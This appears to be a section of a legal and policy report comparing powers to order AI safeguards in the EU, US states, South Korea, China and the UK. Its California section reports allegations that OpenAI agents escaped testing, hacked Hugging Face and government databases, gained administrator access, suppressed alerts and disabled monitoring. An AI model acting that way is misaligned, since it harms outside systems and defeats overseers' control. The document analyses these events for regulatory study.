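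In the older X case, the Commission wrote its order differently and left the company to propose the fixes. When it fined X in December 2025, it gave the company 60 working days to explain how it would fix the checkmarks and 90 to deal with its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. X drafted an action plan on transparency and data access, which the Commission accepted on 16 July 2026 (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meanwhile, X was asking the General Court to annul the decision behind the fine, so a company can challenge a decision while working out how to comply with it.

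Letting the company write the plan draws on its knowledge. But the process took more than seven months, which is a long time to leave a dangerous AI model unchanged.

### Apple's features for connected devices

The Apple decisions are the best example of the Commission writing detailed technical requirements itself. Article 6(7) of the DMA requires Apple to give other companies free and effective access to features controlled by its iPhone and iPad operating systems. On 19 September 2024, the Commission opened two "specification proceedings" to specify what Apple had to do to comply. It held technical meetings with Apple and developers, consulted the public on draft measures in December, and adopted both decisions on 19 March 2025.

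The first decision covers nine features that headphones, watches and other devices use to work with an iPhone. The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* sets out what each feature must do and by when, as these examples show.

| Feature | What other companies' products must be able to do | Final deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range wireless chip (NFC) | Let a ring or bracelet receive card details from the phone | End of 2025 |
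| Notifications | Show iPhone notifications on a watch and react to them | 1 June 2026 |
| Pairing | Connect a headset by bringing it near the phone | 1 June 2026 |
| File transfer | Offer an alternative to Apple's AirDrop | End of 2026 |
| Audio switching | Move sound automatically between two devices | 1 June 2027 |

Apple had to release test versions of some features months before the final deadline so that developers would have time to find faults. The decision also covers technology that doesn't exist yet. Once version 5.0 of a particular Wi-Fi standard comes out, Apple has to support it in its next release, within nine months at the latest.

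The second decision covers how Apple handles requests for access to further features. Apple has 20 working days to decide whether a request is eligible and 40 to send a project plan. It must finish the work within 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on its complexity. A developer whose request fails can ask for an internal review and then go to an independent conciliator. Apple must publish annual figures on requests and tell the Commission about every rejection.

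Neither decision found that Apple had broken the law. The European Commission's *Interoperability* explains that a specification decision therefore carries no fine. It is still binding, and under the DMA the Commission can fine a company that ignores the specified measures. A mitigation order likewise involves no finding of a breach and no fine, but a developer can be fined for ignoring it.

Apple said the rules were "bad for our products and our users" (MacRumors, *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products'*, 2025). It asked the General Court to annul both decisions, arguing that they would harm privacy and innovation and benefit "data-hungry" companies such as Meta (Digital Watch, *Apple sues European Commission over DMA interoperability ruling*). It also claimed that the Commission exceeded its powers, violated the Charter and made mistakes when it imposed technical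 measures for Wi-Fi, audio switching and pairing (MLex, *Apple appeals EU Commission decision on interoperability under DMA*, 2025).

Apple's lawsuit didn't stop the deadlines. The company added the required Wi-Fi technology to its operating system in 2025 while the case continued. But Apple can also limit the effect of such duties by withholding features from Europe. In 2024 it withheld a feature that lets users control an iPhone from a Mac, citing the DMA. An AI provider could withhold its next model in the same way.

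In July 2026, the General Court dismissed Apple's challenge to its designation under the DMA, as the Law Society of Ireland's *EU court dismisses Apple core-service challenge* (2026) reports. Apple had disputed whether the law applies to its App Store and iOS, and had also challenged the interoperability duty. FSFE, a free-software group that opposed Apple in the case, welcomed the ruling in its *Legal Corner* (2026) as leaving that duty intact. Separate cases about the two specification decisions still appear to be pending.

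### What carries over to systemic risk

| Case | Speed | Precision of the demand | Who can check compliance | Result in court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29 days from ban to return | List of changes, with most methods left to OpenAI | Users can check notices, but not easily age checks | Fine annulled because the wrong authority imposed it |
| Grok's training data | Agreement in the same week as the application | Three months of posts, identified by date | Mainly X itself | No ruling |
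| Grok's images | First restriction within days, case open after 311 | No public target | Anyone who can use the image tool | No binding measure to challenge |
| Apple | Six months to decide, then up to 26 to comply | Nine features with separate deadlines | Developers who want access | Apparently pending |

OpenAI and X had the most to lose by waiting, and they made changes fastest. OpenAI couldn't serve Italian users until it met the conditions, and a judge might have imposed wider limits on X's training. In the slower cases, the companies could keep their products on the market while they argued. A temporary suspension like the one suggested for Model M would put similar pressure on an AI provider. However, four cases are too few to prove that this pressure speeds up changes, and the quick changes were also easier to make.

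The Apple decisions show that the Commission can write precise technical requirements. In those decisions, it could use Apple's own products as the standard and require Apple to give others equally effective access. An AI safeguard such as a filter against cyberattacks has no such natural comparison, so the Commission would have to choose an acceptable success rate for attacks and justify it.

Apple's competitors also have a commercial reason to test every feature and report faults. An AI model's customers have less reason to check that its filters are strict enough, and some would prefer weaker ones. Criminals will look for gaps but won't report them. The Commission would therefore need to pay evaluators to do the work that Apple's competitors do for free. The Grok image case suggests that some of these tests can be simple, since ordinary users could see the failures that Wired and Reuters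 reported. Outside checks wouldn't be enough for a hidden danger, such as a model that behaves well only during tests.

The six months of drafting would be hard to repeat for AI, because a provider might replace the model before the first deadline. The Apple decisions partly solve this problem by covering future versions of the operating system, but a mitigation order would be harder to extend to new models because it depends on an evaluation of a particular one. The public consultation would also be hard to repeat, because publishing a filter's weak points would help attackers, while developers can safely comment on how a headset should connect to a phone.

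Apple's pending cases could provide the first ruling on how much technical detail the Commission may impose on a single company. If Apple wins because the Commission exceeded its powers, AI providers will argue that the vaguer term "mitigation measures" in Article 93 allows even less detail. A win for the Commission would give only limited support to mitigation orders, because Apple already had a legal duty to open its features and the decisions only spelled that duty out, whereas a mitigation order can require a safeguard not found in any earlier rule.

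## Can authorities outside the European Union order safeguards?

Some authorities can order safeguards, but in the United States an official who wants to change how a company builds or tests AI models usually has to persuade a judge. California has sued OpenAI to force such changes, and nine other states have also sued the company. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that any of these cases had led to an order. In South Korea and China, officials can give orders themselves, but only after a company has broken the rules. Officials in the United Kingdom have no comparable power over AI models.

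### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's foundation and its business arm, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court. The case centres on the attack on Hugging Face, but Bonta also challenges more broadly how OpenAI tests its models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company removes safeguards during training and experiments while assuring the public that it keeps them under strict control. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

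The complaint also describes agents breaking into foreign government databases and gaining administrator-level access to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they aren't 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number still helps the state by making the attack look like part of a pattern.

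Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force the company to introduce monitoring and secure testing environments. The Commission could ask for much the same safeguards in a mitigation order.

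The state also seeks up to $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the judge counted each of 80 escapes as one violation, the two named defendants would owe at most $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2), a small sum for OpenAI. But California courts can also count misleading messages as violations. In 2022, an appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for its marketing of surgical mesh. The amount therefore depends heavily on whether the judge counts escapes or misleading messages.

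OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). It says it has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and cooperated with Bonta's office. Pointing to other laboratories is a weak legal defence, since a company can't usually excuse a dangerous practice by showing that its competitors do the same. The strengthened safeguards matter more, because a judge won't order a company to fix something it has already fixed. Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety*, published a week after the filing, mentions no action by the court, and none had become public by early December.

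### What the state has to prove

California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and lets a judge issue whatever orders are needed to stop them. A judge decides these claims without a jury, as the state's Supreme Court confirmed in *Nationwide Biweekly Administration v. Superior Court* (2020). Bonta must show that his account is more likely than not true.

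Deception is probably the easiest claim to prove. The state needs to show that OpenAI's statements about its testing were likely to mislead the public, but it doesn't have to find a customer who relied on them and lost money. Yet the claim supports only a modest order, because OpenAI could correct exaggerated statements about its safeguards by rewriting its website, without changing the safeguards themselves.

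To change the tests themselves, the state has to show that they were unlawful or unfair. It alleges that OpenAI allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. But computer-crime laws generally punish people who do this knowingly, and there is no evidence that anyone at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Bonta answers that the company knew its models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment anyway.

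The second claim, public nuisance, fits this argument better. It covers conduct that substantially and unreasonably interferes with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK, the state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. OpenAI could respond that the tests help it discover dangers before release. The state's best reply is that OpenAI could run the same tests in better isolation.

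Nuisance law began with problems such as smoke and blocked roads, and courts disagree about how far it extends. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint companies responsible for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was poisonous. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply the state's nuisance law to Johnson & Johnson's marketing of opioid painkillers. California's broader approach favours Bonta, but the lead paint was already in people's homes, whereas he has to persuade the judge that an attack on one company, together with the other incidents, threatens the public at large.

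The state can seek an injunction before a disaster happens, but it must show a real threat of future harm, because an injunction is meant to prevent harm rather than punish past conduct. OpenAI's own disclosures may help the state show that threat. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

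### How a court order differs from a mitigation order

The European Commission investigates a model, decides what the provider must do, and defends that decision in court only if the provider sues. By contrast, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has to win in court before OpenAI must do anything.

| | California injunction | EU mitigation order |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A judge, after hearing both sides | The Commission, subject to later review by judges |
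| What the authority must show | A nuisance, or an unlawful, unfair or deceptive practice | Serious and substantiated concern of systemic risk |
| Main evidence | Company documents, witnesses and experts | The Commission's own evaluation of the model |
| Must someone have suffered harm? | No, but there must be a real threat | No |
| Can it cover testing before release? | Yes | Doubtful |
| Penalty for disobedience | Contempt of court, and up to $6,000 per violation | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

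Suppose the hypothetical Model M were sold in California, and its provider had described its filters honestly and broken no law. In the EU, an evaluation that found a serious danger would be enough for a mitigation order. California Attorney General Rob Bonta could not allege deception, so he would have to claim unfairness or nuisance. Those claims are much less certain to succeed when customers use a product lawfully but criminals misuse it.

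For the July attack, California is better placed than the European Union to order safeguards. Unlike the AI Act, California's Unfair Competition Law and nuisance law have no exemption for testing before release. OpenAI also has its headquarters in San Francisco, so a California court can supervise the company where it makes its decisions. An injunction requiring OpenAI to isolate its tests properly would protect computers in Europe as well.

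The Commission has better access to technical evidence than Bonta because it can examine a model directly. Bonta started with subpoenas, or formal demands for information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports Bonta's complaint that OpenAI answered them with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. Now that he has sued, Bonta can use pre-trial disclosure to question OpenAI's staff under oath and ask the judge to compel answers. This may reveal more than a model evaluation would about what managers knew, but less about what the model can do.

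### How fast a court could act

A Californian court can hear an urgent request within days. In April 2026, a woman using the name Jane Doe asked the San Francisco court for a temporary order requiring OpenAI to cut off a particular ChatGPT user and make sure he hadn't opened new accounts. Her *Ex Parte Application for TRO* (2026), dated 10 April, listed a hearing for 13 April. A judge can understand and enforce such a request much more easily than a new design for a research laboratory.

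The state's more realistic option is a preliminary injunction, which applies until the trial. Under *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a public authority is enforcing a law that specifically authorises injunctions and will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can overcome this presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm. This rule is more favourable to the authority than the ordinary rule is to private plaintiffs. By early December there was no public sign that Bonta had asked for a preliminary injunction.

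A case about ride-hailing apps suggests how long a first decision might take. California and three cities sued Uber and Lyft in the same court in May 2020 for treating drivers as contractors. The judge granted a preliminary injunction 97 days later. An appeals court put the injunction on hold, then upheld it in October, but voters changed the law in November before the injunction had any effect. At the same pace, a first decision on OpenAI's tests would come in late February 2027.

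In California, an appeal automatically suspends an injunction that requires a company to do something new, but usually not one that forbids it from doing something. An order to build a monitoring system could therefore be suspended until the appeal ended, while a ban on cyber tests in internet-connected environments could apply at once. Judges look at an order's real effect, so Bonta couldn't avoid the suspension just by rewording a requirement as a ban.

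A full nuisance case can take far longer. Santa Clara County sued the lead-paint makers in 2000, and the case did not settle until 2019. By the time OpenAI's case reached a final judgment, the models that attacked Hugging Face would probably be obsolete. An order about testing practices would still be useful, because it could apply to every later model.

### Florida, eight other states and the nonprofits

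Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 and asked for a temporary injunction on 28 September. According to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026), the injunction would stop OpenAI from developing any model without safeguards and approval from an independent third party. It would also stop the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida and from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

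Uthmeier quotes the industry's own warnings as evidence, arguing in the motion that "they have asked the government to tie them to the mast." But as OpenAI pointed out in its reply, a company that asks for rules covering the whole industry hasn't agreed to a ban on itself alone. The reported demands also don't specify who the third party would be or what a model would have to achieve to get approval.

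According to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI from developing new AI*, the order might not have force outside Florida, because the law Uthmeier cites makes injunctions "effective throughout the state". A ban on offering ChatGPT to Florida's children fits within that limit, but a ban on developing models in California is much harder to fit. OpenAI tried to move the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to state court (Dickerson (2026), in *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Uthmeier's motion for the order was still pending on 12 November, 45 days after he filed it (Hindustan Times, *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*).

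On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. Most of their allegations concern harm to ChatGPT's users, such as dangerous medical advice and encouragement of self-harm. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the demands would also restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI could show that those models are aligned with human values.

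No accepted test exists for such alignment, so a judge would have trouble telling whether OpenAI had obeyed. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out an order with a similar problem. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, had ordered a medical laboratory to make its data security "reasonable", and the court rejected this because the order didn't specify what the company had to do. Demands for specific testing environments, like California's, are less vulnerable to this objection.

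Four nonprofits made the broadest demand on 12 November, when they asked the San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Unlike an attorney general, private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue under the Unfair Competition Law. The nonprofits say the threat from AI forced them to divert resources from other work. California's Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, so the suit may survive a challenge to the nonprofits' right to sue. Even so, a judge is unlikely to halt new models across an entire industry on that basis.

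### What the new state AI laws add

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, requires large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But SB 53 doesn't let officials choose a safeguard and order a developer to adopt it. A stronger bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down and allowed the attorney general to seek injunctions, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

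SB 53 also defines reportable incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody has reported either in the Hugging Face attack. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring can count without any injury, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The agents that disabled OpenAI's monitoring come closer to this second category.

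SB 53 could still help the state get an injunction. The Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of many other laws as an unlawful practice, so Bonta could argue that a developer which ignored its own published framework had broken both laws. The judge could then order the company to follow the framework. This would make the framework enforceable, but the company would have written it and could weaken the next version. Developers may also dispute that they breached SB 53 at all. In February, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and the company denied it (Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026)).

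New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, imposes similar duties to publish safety plans and report incidents. The version the legislature first passed also banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law. Separately, New York's attorney general can seek injunctions against businesses that repeatedly commit fraud or break the law.

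Illinois's SB 315 adds audits from 2028. An auditor can find that a filter doesn't work but can't make the developer replace it. The audit report is more likely to matter as evidence in court, because a developer that read about a danger and did nothing will struggle to convince a judge that the harm was unforeseeable.

### What the federal government can do

The White House accord of September 2026 relies on the companies' cooperation, and the government can't fine a company for leaving it. OpenAI agreed under the accord to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro. A company that publicly claimed to allow such assessments and then obstructed them could face a deception case under state law or from the FTC.

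The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can order companies to stop unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair only if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. An AI company's careless testing might meet this definition. But the FTC's powers weren't designed for models that could help someone start an epidemic. *LabMD* also shows that an FTC order needs specific instructions.

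Export controls give the government a more direct power. The Commerce Department can require a licence, with conditions attached, before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. Export-control orders delayed the EU's tests of Mythos, for example. These rules govern who abroad may use a model, but they don't give the department a general power to demand better filters for American users.

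Congress could create such a power. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would require developers to put advanced systems through a federal testing programme before release. A developer that released one without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill leaves most decisions about permanent controls to later legislation, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The Associated Press expects the Democrats' victory in November to improve the chances of regulation, though President Trump could still veto a bill.

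### The likely American objections

A developer could argue that an order violates the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal judge in Florida wasn't prepared, at an early stage of the case, to treat a chatbot's output as speech. The argument is weak against an order to isolate tests, because breaking into a computer isn't speech. It is stronger against an order to filter what a chatbot says about viruses, and stronger still against Florida's demand for approval before development, which resembles requiring a licence to publish.

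Disclosure duties can raise the same objection. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social networks to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. Reports about a model's ability to attack computers are more factual, so SB 53 should be easier to defend.

**Federal pre-emption.** Federal law overrides conflicting state law, but Congress hasn't passed a general law on AI safety that could conflict with California's claims. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so the task force has to find a legal ground and win in court. Bonta's choice of old, general consumer protection and nuisance laws may protect his case, because a future federal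 statute aimed at state AI rules might not override them.

OpenAI could also argue that California is regulating business in other states, which the Constitution restricts. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were outside the state. California has an easier case against OpenAI because the company is based there, while Florida would have to defend an order aimed mostly at work in another state.

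Until 2024, US federal courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, so judges now decide for themselves what a federal law means. If Congress let an agency order "appropriate safeguards" and the agency used this power to ban a model, judges wouldn't have to accept its view that a ban is a safeguard. Congress can reduce this uncertainty by listing the permitted measures or by clearly giving the agency discretion. *Loper Bright* doesn't directly affect Bonta's case, because he is asking a state court to apply state law.

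American and European judges differ less in their deference to regulators than it may appear. EU judges also interpret the AI Act for themselves, and American judges can still defer to an agency's technical findings, because *Loper Bright* concerns the meaning of laws. A larger obstacle is *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), which gave defendants a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission seeks penalties for fraud. A federal AI agency might therefore have to go to court for fines that the European Commission can impose itself.

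### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to giving an official the Commission's power. Article 32 requires developers of the largest AI systems to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life. The government set the threshold for these systems at 10^26 training operations, ten times the figure at which the EU presumes a model has high-impact capabilities. Under Article 40, the science ministry can investigate a suspected breach, inspect documents and premises, and order the company to stop or correct the breach.

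The ministry can order a new safeguard only from a company that has breached the law. This limit may matter little in practice, because if a developer left a serious danger unaddressed, the ministry could say that the developer had breached its duty to mitigate risks. The Commission's compliance power doesn't cover the equivalent EU duty.

The penalty is the weak point in Korea's law. A company that ignores a corrective order risks a fine of up to 30 million won, less than €20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. A large developer could pay the fine more easily than it could retrain a filter. If it obeyed, it would more likely do so to protect its reputation or its relations with the government than to avoid the fine.

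China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) give officials more power. Under Article 21, officials first apply the penalties in existing laws, such as those on cybersecurity and data. Where those laws contain no penalty, officials can warn a provider and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Article 19 requires providers to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors.

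Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing it, correct the problem through measures such as further training of the model, and report it. Illegal content includes political material that the government considers subversive, so the power that could stop a chatbot from helping with a weapon also stops it from criticising the state. The Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exclude research and development that hasn't reached the public, so they would apply poorly to an accident like OpenAI's.

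### The United Kingdom

Britain has some of the world's most experienced model testers but no law that lets them order a safeguard. AISI tests models under arrangements with their developers. If it found that a model could attack hospitals, it could tell the developer, warn ministers and publish its results, but the developer could lawfully leave the model unchanged.

Other British regulators have narrower powers. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can require an online service that has broken its duties to take specific steps, and can fine it up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The Act was written for search engines and services where users share content, so it covers some chatbots but not the underlying models. The data protection regulator can order changes to how a company uses personal data, much as Italy's did with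 ChatGPT.

| Place | Who can order a safeguard | What must come first | Main consequence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | The Commission | An evaluation that raises serious concern | Fine of up to 3% of turnover |
| California | A court | Proof of a nuisance or an illegal business practice | Contempt of court |
| South Korea | The science ministry | A breach of the AI Basic Act | Fine of up to 30 million won |
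| China | Several government authorities | A breach of the rules | Suspension of the service |
| United Kingdom | Nobody, for models as such | Not applicable | Not applicable |
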